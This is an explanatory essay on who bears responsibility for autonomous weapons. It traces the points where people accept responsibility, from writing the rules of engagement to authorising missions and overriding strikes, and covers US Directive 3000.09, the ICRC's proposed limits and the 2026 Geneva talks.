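# Who accepts responsibility for an autonomous weapon: writing its rules, authorising its missions and overriding its decisions

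## Autonomous weapons and the points where people accept responsibility

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. People design the weapon, write its rules and switch it on, but no one approves the individual strikes. An inquiry into a strike therefore has to begin with people who acted hours or months earlier, or with someone who was watching and could have stopped it, whereas an inquiry into an ordinary shooting can begin with whoever pulled the trigger.

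In their 2009 paper *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, listed the moments at which people could take responsibility for an autonomous weapon, and designed software that would make them do so explicitly. An acceptance point is a step at which an identified person takes on responsibility for part of what the weapon does. How much responsibility a person can really take on at that step depends on what is still undecided when they reach it, which varies with the weapon.

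### Who picks the target

With some armed machines, a person makes the whole decision. In a collection from UNODA (2017), the United Nations disarmament office, Arkin gives the example of the drones the United States has used for air attacks. A remote operator chooses the target and decides to fire.

Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy is an autonomous weapon that its crew can launch into an area without knowing where any target is. According to the lawyer Aurel Sari in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the Harpy circles, searches for radar signals, compares each one with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, it breaks off.

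The Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, is a supervised autonomous weapon. It can find and shoot at a missile by itself while a sailor watches and can stop the attack. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that sets American policy, counts supervised weapons as autonomous because the operator can end an attack but doesn't have to act for one to happen. President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in June 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

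Choosing a type of target is different from choosing a particular target. Under the American definitions, a missile that an operator sends against one particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, because a human picked the formation, while a missile that searches for any tank of a certain model is autonomous. Diplomats have made much the same distinction. On 4 September 2026 the 128 states in the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on the basic elements of a definition, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced. According to Sari, the draft that went into that last session treated a weapon as autonomous even if humans had fixed the set of possible targets or their characteristics. An army can therefore truthfully say that humans chose an autonomous weapon's targets when they chose only the type of target.

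The Turkish broadcaster A News points out that none of this requires artificial intelligence. The operator of any of these weapons may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where.

### Law and orders

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the international rules on conduct in armed conflict, and three of their duties matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, so they must tell these apart from civilians and civilian property. Proportionality prohibits an attack when the incidental civilian harm is likely to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Civilian deaths do not by themselves make an attack unlawful. Precautions in attack are the feasible steps that spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a smaller warhead, or picking whichever of two equally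 useful targets puts civilians in less danger.

These questions are hard when a human has a particular radar in view, and harder when the object is still unknown. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the object in law, and confirming that the weapon is about to hit that same object. An officer can decide well in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but that doesn't establish that the shape a sensor has just detected is a rocket launcher and not, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. When the weapon selects the target, the machine has to confirm this itself after launch.

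The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes this law, holds instead that the attack begins at activation, when the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period, will be lawful. Sari answers that there is nothing yet to classify at activation, and that the Red Cross itself wants attackers to keep gathering information during an attack. Sari has the stronger argument about classification, since nobody can confirm the identity of an object that nobody has found. But the Red Cross's practical advice is still sound, because a person who activates a weapon for twenty minutes over an empty stretch of sea can predict what it will hit far better than one who releases it over a province for a day.

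Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority on when, where and against whom its troops may use force. The Department of Defense lists them separately from the law of war among the things an operator must follow. A general may use them to forbid what the law allows, such as firing into a certain town before dark, but not to allow what the law forbids. A soldier who fires at a lawful target in that town at noon has therefore disobeyed an order but has not necessarily committed a war crime. The laws of war mostly prohibit actions, while rules of engagement can also require soldiers to attack. Arkin and colleagues build on this difference in their design, where the weapon may attack only if it has an order to do so and no prohibition applies.

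### Three meanings of responsibility

Suppose an officer must check a list of protected sites before each launch. She is responsible for the check in the sense that she has a duty to make it, whether or not anything goes wrong. If she skips it out of laziness and a hospital burns, she is also responsible in the sense that she is morally to blame. To hold her legally liable, a court needs a defined offence and proof of its elements, which often include what she knew or intended.

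The three can easily occur separately. If she does the check carefully and the list turns out to be wrong, she has met her duty and probably deserves no blame. But she has done wrong if she skips the check on a night when nothing happens, even though there is no civilian death for a war-crimes court to investigate.

Arkin and colleagues use "responsibility" to cover duty, blame and liability. They want an operator to take on a duty by acknowledging each rule before a mission. They mean blame when they quote the philosopher Michael Walzer on the "burden of guilt" that falls on a leader who breaks the laws of war. They mean liability when they ask for a trail that leads investigators back to the criminals after a crime. A signature establishes the duty fairly directly and can help to prove what the signer had read, but blame and liability depend on further facts about what the person understood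 and could have prevented.

Governments have been reluctant to let responsibility pass to the machine. In its *Statement on Box V* (March 2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed a line in the diplomats' draft under which responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The draft's legal form is still undecided. The coalition added that neither responsibility nor accountability means much unless humans have meaningful control of the weapon.

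### The 2009 list

Arkin and colleagues wanted people to accept responsibility explicitly because they disagreed with critics who said that responsibility for these weapons could not be assigned. They believed that naming a person at every step would make it possible to trace who was responsible for a crime. They also expected people to decide more carefully once the system had made clear what they were accepting responsibility for.

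Their paper discusses command authorisation before the writing of the rules, although the writing happens first. The rules have to be written in words, and then someone has to turn them into the constraint set, the machine-readable rules that the weapon checks before it fires.

| Acceptance point | Who acts | When | What that person can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoring the rules | The officer who drafts the rules of engagement | Often months ahead, with orders for a particular mission added later | The law, the aims of the campaign and the likely kinds of target, but little about the place |
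| Translating the rules | A second person, typically an engineer | After the drafting and before anyone uses the rules | How the code behaved in tests, but not every situation it will meet |
| Command authorisation | The commander who approves the mission and the operator who accepts its rules | Shortly before launch | The area, the hours, the permitted kinds of target and the latest intelligence, but not which target the weapon will find |
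| Override | The operator alone to stop an attack; two people to permit one that the weapon has refused | During the mission | Whatever the sensors show, in the time left |

Arkin and colleagues add a check that only military personnel are in charge of the weapon, reasoning that civilian operators have no legal authority to conduct lethal operations. They count this check among the levels at which people accept responsibility, but it works more like an eligibility requirement, since nobody accepts any responsibility by passing it.

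The paper mostly discusses authorisation and overrides. It gives only a paragraph or so to the people who write and translate the rules, though it claims that "great responsibility" will vest in them. American policy has a similar emphasis, with the Department of Defense asking those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to take appropriate care in following the law and the rules of engagement. That instruction does not mention the people who wrote the weapon's rules, although they and the engineers have settled much of what the weapon will do before the commander and operator become involved.

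### One mission, from the rules to the report

An army that wants to destroy the mobile radars guiding an enemy's missiles might use an unmanned aircraft built to Arkin's design to hunt them.

In March a staff officer writes the rules of engagement for the campaign with a military lawyer's help. One rule prohibits any attack within 300 metres of a medical building, a distance she chose herself to leave a margin. Her signature on the rules is the first point where someone accepts responsibility. When she signs, she knows the law and the enemy's equipment, but she does not know where the radars will be in June.

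In April an engineer turns her sentence into code. He makes "medical building" an entry on a digital map and the 300 metres a distance from that entry's coordinates. This creates a forbidding constraint, a rule that blocks an attack when its conditions are true. He runs it through simulated attacks until he is satisfied, then signs, which is the second acceptance point.

On 9 June the commander decides to send the aircraft into a valley between four and six the next morning. The staff officer writes an order for this mission alone, to attack any enemy air-defence radar transmitting inside the valley. The engineer encodes it, and both sign again. The order becomes an obligating constraint, a rule that requires an attack when its conditions are true. The weapon may not fire without one. The commander reads the evening's intelligence, which reports radars in the valley and hardly any traffic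 at night, and approves the mission. His approval is the third acceptance point, and he gives it knowing where and when the aircraft will operate but not which targets it will attack.

At 03:40 the operator logs in. The system confirms that he is a soldier and that his training is up to date. Then the responsibility advisor, the component that tells people what they are accepting and records their acceptance, takes him through the mission's rules. He types his name to complete the authorisation, then launches.

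At 04:25 the aircraft detects a radar and matches it to the library. The map shows no medical building within 300 metres. The ethical governor, which tests each proposed attack against the constraint set, finds no violation, and the aircraft fires. No one accepts responsibility at this moment. The operator could have intervened but saw no reason to.

At 04:50 the aircraft finds a second radar. On the video, a farm lorry pulls up beside it and people climb down. The operator has a few seconds to think, and he presses stop. This is a stop override, a human command that prevents an attack the machine would have made. He needs nobody's permission for it, but it is still an acceptance point, because he has left in place a radar that may help to shoot down a friendly pilot that afternoon.

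At 05:10 the aircraft's software blocks an attack on a third radar because its map shows a clinic 200 metres away. The operator has heard that the clinic closed in May, so he asks for a firing override, a command that permits a blocked attack. His superior has to confirm it separately. She has only his word about the clinic, and declines. If she had agreed, the two of them would have accepted responsibility for the whole attack. Arkin and colleagues regard a machine under override as an extension of the soldier, and they want the system to immediately notify military lawyers and international authorities of any override of the laws of war.

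By nine o'clock, a report lists the names of the staff officer, the engineer, the commander and the operator, with the time at which each accepted responsibility and what each had read. It also records that the first radar stood next to a clinic and that the strike killed two patients. The clinic had opened in May, after the engineer loaded his map.

An investigator can ask whether the engineer should have built in a warning for when the map grew old, and whether the commander should have asked for the map's date. Perhaps one of them was careless. But the rule was sound, the code did what the rule required, and the operator saw a radar on his screen and no sign of a clinic. The clerk who was supposed to keep the map current never signed anything, because the 2009 list has no acceptance point for that job. If nobody in the chain meets the conditions for being answerable, yet someone ought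 to be, the two deaths fall into what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

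## Government approval of weapons and rules on human control

Long before the staff officer drafted her rules for the valley, someone had to decide that her army could have such an aircraft. Arkin and colleagues left that decision off their 2009 list, but it fits the definition of an acceptance point because identified officials vouch for how the weapon will behave, and the people who later write its rules and send it on missions rely on that assurance.

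### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. No outside body checks the state's review, and the state doesn't have to publish it. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and it reviews weapons under its own rules. The Department of Defense requires a review under domestic and international law whenever a military service plans to buy or modify an autonomous weapon.

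The reviewing lawyer first looks for a treaty that bans the weapon outright, as treaties ban biological weapons and blinding lasers. No treaty bans autonomous weapons in general, so the lawyer then has to decide whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning nobody can reliably direct it at a military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross revised in March 2026, gives the example of a weapon whose machine learning keeps changing its behaviour after activation. If the user can't predict what such a weapon will do, it may be unlawful everywhere. A Harpy is much easier to clear because its library of radars is fixed.

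Many weapons are lawful only in some places. A radar-hunting aircraft might be lawful over open sea but not over a city, so a careful lawyer approves it for particular uses, and someone else has to keep it within them. The lawyer also cannot judge whether an attack is proportionate before anyone has planned it, so the people who authorise the mission have to make that judgement.

In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of the lawyers receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials who reject a request to use such a weapon must sign an explanation, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Ten days is probably enough to review a launcher that fires nets, but it's tight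 for a gun that picks its own targets near a town, unless the test data are very good.

### Who approves an American autonomous weapon

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 of January 2023 requires an additional senior review for some autonomous weapons. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it is fielded (put into operational use). The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking American officer, sign both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

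Formal development starts fairly late, after engineers have matured the technology. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that it does not limit research, prototyping or experiments. Engineers may therefore have built a working weapon before the three officials first see it.

| What the officials must verify | Before formal development | Before fielding |
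|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, doctrine and training let them exercise it |
| Limits on attacks | The weapon keeps to the time and area its users intend, or else stops or asks the operator for more input | No separate finding, though the general testing rules cover the same point |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the data and the use |
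| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including against enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon in those conditions, and engineers have shown they can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The directive defines "minimises" as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels, rather than to the lowest possible level, while still meeting the mission's objectives. It puts no number on "acceptable", so the officials have to decide how many unintended attacks they will tolerate.

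The monitoring requirement is directly relevant to the two deaths in the valley, because an out-of-date map is the sort of data problem that the officials must be sure someone will notice. If the aircraft had been American, three senior officials would have approved it partly because of its monitoring system. An investigator could ask them what the system was and who ran it, although the map clerk would still not have signed anything.

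Some evidence suggests that monitoring gets neglected. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog. Officials on three projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and officials on four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets. The sample was small, since the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and they included surveillance and decision tools as well as targeting systems. The office that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February, so officials who want help with monitoring may have trouble getting it.

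### Exemptions and waivers

The senior review doesn't apply to semi-autonomous weapons, because an operator picks their targets. It also doesn't apply to supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and unmanned vessels, or that defend a base, ship or vehicle with people in it against attacks too sudden or too numerous to handle by hand. These defensive weapons are exempt only if they fire solely at equipment. A gun that shoots down incoming drones over a barracks is therefore exempt, but it would need all six approvals to select and fire at incoming soldiers. The last exemption covers autonomous weapons, such as jammers, that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

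So the Phalanx is exempt, but a weapon like the Harpy is not. The directive does not apply at all to some weapons, including cyber weapons and mines. The ICRC regards mines as simple autonomous weapons, since they too strike whatever triggers their sensors.

Commanders may not use an exempt weapon in a way that the exemption doesn't cover. A weapon that has already passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The meaning of "substantially" matters a lot for a weapon that gets new software every few weeks. The service that owns the weapon has to submit it for review, so in practice the service first judges whether a change is big enough. It can ask a Pentagon working group for advice.

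If there is an urgent military need, any official who takes part in the senior review may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive it. A waiver removes the approvals and findings in the table above, but not the testing rules or the duty to carry out a legal review, which appear elsewhere in the directive. It also can't suspend the laws of war. The directive sets no limit on how long a waiver lasts.

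Congress has begun to ask for more information. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires the Defense Secretary to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. Some of this may go into a classified annex. A separate law requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The public gets much less information. When reporters asked in 2023, a spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), and outsiders can't tell how often officials refuse approval.

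### What "human judgment" requires

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment ...". This applies to exempt weapons too. Those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must act "with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war", and follow applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

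The directive requires an informed human decision before the use of force, but that decision can come well before the weapon has found a target. The Congressional Research Service (2026) likewise reads it as requiring a human to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. Many people, including senior defence officials, have wrongly taken the directive to mean that a human must approve each attack. Horowitz writes that the words "human in the loop" appear nowhere in it and that the omission was intentional.

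Horowitz finds enough human judgment in three cases. In the first, a commander authorises the Phalanx gun to protect the ship, and a sailor switches it to automatic when more missiles are coming than people can track. In the second, an air-to-air missile of the near future might search for its own target where the enemy is jamming communications. A commander has authorised force and someone has launched the missile, but nobody can call it back after that. In the third, which is further off, an uncrewed aircraft might enter a war zone with orders to shoot down enemy bombers, and the commander who approved the mission is accountable. Horowitz is more cautious about an autonomous tank, because the ground is cluttered with things that are hard to classify, and he expects people to supervise one closely.

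Horowitz is right about the text, but his cases show how much the phrase "appropriate levels" leaves open. The sailor at the Phalanx can see missiles coming, while the commander of the uncrewed aircraft knows only that bombers might turn up. An American white paper of 2018, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, and even between functions of one weapon. This flexibility is reasonable, because a rule strict enough for a tank in a town would forbid the automatic mode of the Phalanx, which has protected ships since 1980. But it leaves an investigator with no standard for deciding whether a commander who approved a mission after five minutes with a map exercised an appropriate level of judgment.

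The United States has resisted the campaigners' alternative, "meaningful human control". According to Horowitz, this is because the phrase implies a degree of supervision that many existing guided missiles don't have, let alone unguided shells.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would write the senior review into law and keep the phrase about human judgment, Arms Control Today reported. The draft would also require supervision by operators, a way to intervene or end an attack, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Horowitz's missile that nobody can call back seems hard to fit under those rules. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

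### The revision that nobody has published

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump gave the Defense Secretary until 3 September, 90 days, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. As of early December, there is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued a revised directive, though it may have done so without announcing it. The law requires the Defense Secretary to tell the defence committees of Congress about any change within 30 days, but the committees don't have to tell anyone else. The 2023 version is the latest that the public can read.

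The Pentagon is already moving to expand its use of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new four-star headquarters for drones and other unmanned systems, with initial capability due by October 2027.

The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what Trump wants from the update. It calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and says earlier administrations slowed AI down with "undue bureaucracy". It also requires AI to be controllable. It defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed, which an army could satisfy by fixing a weapon after it had hit the wrong building.

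Commanders "shall remain responsible and accountable for ensuring that these obligations are met". The obligations, set out in the lines just before, forbid using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and protect Americans' civil liberties and privacy. None of them concerns targeting, although the sentence is easily misread as covering what commanders' weapons hit. A commander whose aircraft bombs a foreign clinic would not have breached these obligations, and would have to answer under the laws of war or the directive's requirement of appropriate care.

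*Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, reads the memorandum more generously. It cites the memorandum as placing accountability at every level of command, to support its case that the revised directive should cover targeting software as well as drones and missiles. That case does not depend on the memorandum, because the directive already defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do. If a program gathers sensor data, chooses a target and sends a drone to hit it without an operator, a review of the drone alone will miss the software that selected the target.

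In April 2026 the Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack, without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the text and reported on it in June, in an article carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in contrast to current systems, in which a human initiates them. It says that fast wars and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and it says unambiguous ethical guidelines are needed but doesn't supply them. Unlike the line in Trump's memorandum, the doctrine's line on commanders' responsibility is about targeting. It holds them responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area and for obeying the laws of war.

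The Pentagon replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This could be true of current practice even if the doctrine describes future practice. But it is an official's description, and no rule in the public directive requires that practice to continue. It also seems inconsistent with the Phalanx, which selects and shoots at missiles in automatic mode, unless the Pentagon doesn't count that older technology as AI.

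Anthropic, whose AI the Pentagon uses on classified networks, tried to hold the department to a stricter standard. In early 2026 it refused to give up contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

### The limits the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricts the rest. The first ban would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose workings and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The second would cover weapons designed or used to target people directly. A soldier who is a lawful target may be wounded or surrender seconds later and gain legal protection, but a weapon that identifies targets by shape and heat may well fail to detect the change.

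All other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, how long and how widely they operate, and how much force they use. Armies could use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. People would have to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. Where necessary, the weapons would instead have to destroy or disable themselves.

The limits on targets rest on a legal distinction between objects that are military objectives by nature, such as warships and military radars, and objects that become military objectives only through their use. A farmhouse, for instance, becomes one when troops fire from it and stops being one when they leave and don't intend to return. A machine can match the first kind to a stored profile quite well, but recognising the second kind depends on what people are doing there and on clues that no profile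 captures.

The valley mission would pass most of these tests. The target was a military radar, the aircraft was limited to two hours and one valley, and an operator was watching and could press a stop button. It would fail the test on civilians because there were clinics in the valley and a farm lorry on the road. The commander could not lawfully have sent the aircraft under the ICRC's proposal, but Directive 3000.09 would have allowed it, provided that senior officials had approved the weapon and he took appropriate care.

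The ICRC says armies mostly stay close to these limits already. They use autonomous weapons mainly against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and almost always with someone watching. The ICRC worries that this is changing, and wants the limits set in a treaty before practice moves further from them.

### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision that all the others support.

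In September 2026, the expert group that had agreed on the basics of a definition also reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reported. The experts left open whether it would be legally binding. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The convention's review conference then met for five days, ending in the early hours of 21 November.

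Most governments at the UN talks supported a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the work would clarify which weapons the laws of war allow states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

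Governments that want a ban point to the risk of malfunction, the difficulty of holding anyone accountable, and doubts about whether a machine can apply distinction and proportionality. The UN human rights office adds that weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. Supporters of a treaty also argue that it is easier to stop a weapon before armies depend on it. The ICRC cites the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before such weapons were in wide use. The comparison is only partly convincing, because armies already use autonomous weapons and find them valuable, while few generals saw a need for blinding lasers.

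The United States argues that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. This is a serious argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but a weaker one against the ICRC's proposal, which would still allow a supervised weapon to hunt warships at sea. It would be strongest against the proposed ban on targeting people, if machines could select human targets more carefully than frightened soldiers. But even Horowitz, who favours these weapons, thinks it is much easier to show that a weapon can recognise ships and planes than that it can tell whether a person is a combatant.

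American officials also say they may have to build such weapons if competitors do, and that they need weapons that keep working when the enemy jams communications. Russia has argued in Geneva that existing law is enough. Everyone agrees that existing law applies, but they dispute whether its general duties are sufficient. Sari and the ICRC have both read those duties carefully and still disagree on whether an attack begins when someone activates the weapon or when the weapon finds its target. A treaty could settle that question, and a political declaration could at least record an answer.

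A new protocol would bind only the states that accepted it. The United States and Russia could in principle allow its adoption and then decline to join, as they did with the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The protocol would then not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons. The alternative is a weaker text that those armies' governments might accept. The expert group has until late 2028 to choose between the two.

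## Who writes the rules of engagement

After officials approve a weapon, someone still has to decide what it may attack in a particular campaign. Militaries do this through rules of engagement written for soldiers, pilots and ships' captains, who can ask a question or use common sense when a rule is unclear. Whoever writes the rules for an autonomous weapon has to settle in advance much of what these people would normally work out for themselves.

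### From the government to the pocket card

Governments classify most of their rules of engagement, but the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (2009) provides an unclassified model that any country can use. Cole, Drew and colleagues, a team of officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, wrote the handbook.

A government first tells its commanders what the mission is for, and it may forbid attacks that the law would allow, such as any attack likely to kill a child. Operations officers then draft the rules with legal and policy advisers. The lawyers work out the legal basis for the mission and what sort of conflict it is, because that determines which law applies. Drafting the rules is hard even when the readers are human. Carswell writes in *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations* that treaties and customary law do not translate easily into coherent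 rules of engagement.

The drafters work from a menu of numbered rules, many of which contain a blank marked "SPECIFY". Rule 30A, for example, permits attacks on declared hostile forces within an area the drafters must name. Rule 31B requires someone to identify the target by sight and by other means the drafters choose from a list, such as thermal imaging or the target's flight path. The drafters can also mark a rule as dormant until a particular commander releases it. They check the whole set against the mission's tasks and send it to national authorities for approval.

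A commander who finds the rules unclear or inadequate must ask higher headquarters to clarify or change them. Commanders may tighten the rules for their own troops but not loosen them. Apart from self-defence, troops have no authority to do anything the rules don't mention.

The United States also keeps standing rules. *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* (Corn) describes them as strategic guidance on the use of force in all military operations. Commanders add rules for each mission. Martins, then a US Army lawyer, found in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (1994) that as many as nine levels of command could elaborate on the rules before they reached a soldier. The rules started as a memo from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and ended as a sergeant's spoken instructions, sometimes with a pocket card.

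Arkin and colleagues want to record the author's responsibility for the rules, but the rules usually have several authors. In the valley mission, one staff officer chose the 300-metre margin around medical buildings, but in a larger headquarters a general might have chosen the distance and a lawyer might have defined a medical building. An investigator would learn more from a record of who made each choice than from a single signature.

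### What a human reader adds

"Hostile intent" is the threat of an imminent use of force. Under the Sanremo model, soldiers who reasonably believe that someone is about to attack may use force first. Cole and colleagues list signs such as aiming a weapon, moving within firing range or illuminating a ship with radar, but add that no checklist can settle whether someone has hostile intent.

Suppose a man with a rifle walks towards a checkpoint. The sentry may know that farmers in the district carry rifles and that this man passes every morning. He can also shout and see whether the man waves or raises the gun. The rule of engagement contains none of this, and its author didn't need to include it.

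American troops in Somalia had a list of things to consider: what weapons a group had, how its members held them, how they treated unarmed civilians, and "other aggressive actions". Martins warned that soldiers might use such a list as a checklist and fire automatically once enough items applied. Conventional software can use it only as a checklist. An engineer could now give the phrase "hostile intent" to a language model, which would supply some of the background that conventional software lacks. But whoever signed the rule couldn't know how the model would interpret the phrase in an untested situation.

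Arkin and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their weapon doesn't have to defend itself. An army can accept the loss of a machine, so the machine can hold its fire until it is hit. But they allow that it might defend soldiers under attack, and a machine that guards a convoy still has to recognise a threat to the people in it.

The phrase "when time and circumstances permit" also relies on the reader's judgement. Cole and colleagues use it to qualify the duty to try warnings and other milder measures before deadly force. A soldier facing an approaching car can judge whether there is time to shout and whether the driver will hear over the engine. Whoever writes a machine's rules has to turn the phrase into a number of seconds and a type of warning, and also decide what the weapon should do if the car slows down but doesn't stop.

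### Failures of wording and briefing

Arkin and colleagues cite Martins for the claim that badly worded or badly explained rules have often contributed to unnecessary deaths and violations of the laws of war. His cases support this, though he is more cautious than they are about how much the rules were to blame.

In October 1983 a lorry carrying a bomb drove into the US Marines' compound at Beirut airport and killed 241 marines and sailors. The sentries' rules-of-engagement card required loaded magazines, but their commander had decided that sentries on interior posts should keep magazines out of their rifles to prevent accidents. The sentries would have had to load before firing, and none fired. Marines at the American embassy had a different card, which classed any attempt to break through the perimeter as a hostile act. An official commission concluded that the rules had contributed to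 a mindset that left the marines less ready. Martins writes that better rules would not have prevented the disaster, since the bomb would probably have caused major damage and many casualties even if it had exploded on the road about 100 metres away.

In Somalia in February 1993, an American soldier, James Mowris, shot and killed an unarmed man who was running away. Mowris said he had fired a warning shot into the dirt. The written rules were five pages long and allowed warning shots in some circumstances, but the platoon had received no proper training on them. His platoon leader testified that if he didn't understand the rules, his soldiers surely didn't. A court-martial convicted Mowris of negligent homicide and criticised the unclear rules, but a senior officer later set the conviction aside. A colonel who served there reported that some soldiers became reluctant to fire even when they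 were being shot at, and that it took weeks to correct this.

Martins also compared how four American units had worded the same basic rule on self-defence. One unit's rules allowed deadly force in response to a clear demonstration of hostile intent, while another's affirmed the right of self-defence but gave returning fire as the only example. A soldier in the second unit would probably still shoot someone who was about to shoot him, because he knows what self-defence means, but a weapon whose programmer encoded only the sentence about returning fire would not shoot until it had been fired on.

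Martins recommended a few simple rules and a lot of practice, because people can hold only about five to nine items in mind and fall back on habit under stress. A machine can store five pages of rules, so automation could remove some of the failures he found in Somalia. But it would make contradictions like the one in Beirut more serious. A person given conflicting orders can ask which to follow, but whoever writes a weapon's rules must decide beforehand which takes precedence. Contradictions may also accumulate, since Martins observed that commanders readily add rules and rarely cancel old ones.

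### Writing for a machine

Before the mission starts, the rules in the Arkin design must set the areas where the weapon may attack and the classes of target it may attack. During the mission, the weapon must also confirm that what it has found belongs to one of those classes. For the radars in the valley, whoever writes the rules would have to settle at least the following.

| Question | Wording that might do for a pilot | What a machine's author has to decide |
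|---|---|---|
| Which targets? | Enemy air-defence radars | Which models count, and whether a captured one does |
| Where? | In the valley | The boundary on the map, and whether it limits the aircraft, the target or both |
| When? | Between four and six | Whether the aircraft may finish an attack that it began at 05:59 |
| How certain? | Positively identify the target | Which sensors have to agree, and how confident the software must be |
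| What if something goes wrong? | Use your judgment | Whether to hold fire, ask the operator or fly home after each type of fault |

If the author leaves out one of these answers, the engineer will have to supply it, because the program needs a value. The engineer may then decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable without noticing that this is a military and legal decision.

How certain a weapon must be of its target is the hardest rule to write in advance, because the right threshold depends on the place. Suppose a weapon recognises radars by their appearance, in a valley with four radars and 2,000 civilian vehicles. At one setting it recognises 95 per cent of radars and mistakes one vehicle in 200 for a radar. If it examined everything once, it would identify about four radars and ten civilian vehicles as targets. At a stricter setting it recognises 75 per cent of radars and mistakes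 one vehicle in 10,000, so it would identify three radars and probably no vehicles. On an empty plain the first setting would be better, because it would find more radars and there would be no vehicles to mistake for them. An officer writing the rules months ahead can't choose sensibly between the settings unless she knows how much traffic there will be, so the threshold belongs in the orders for each mission.

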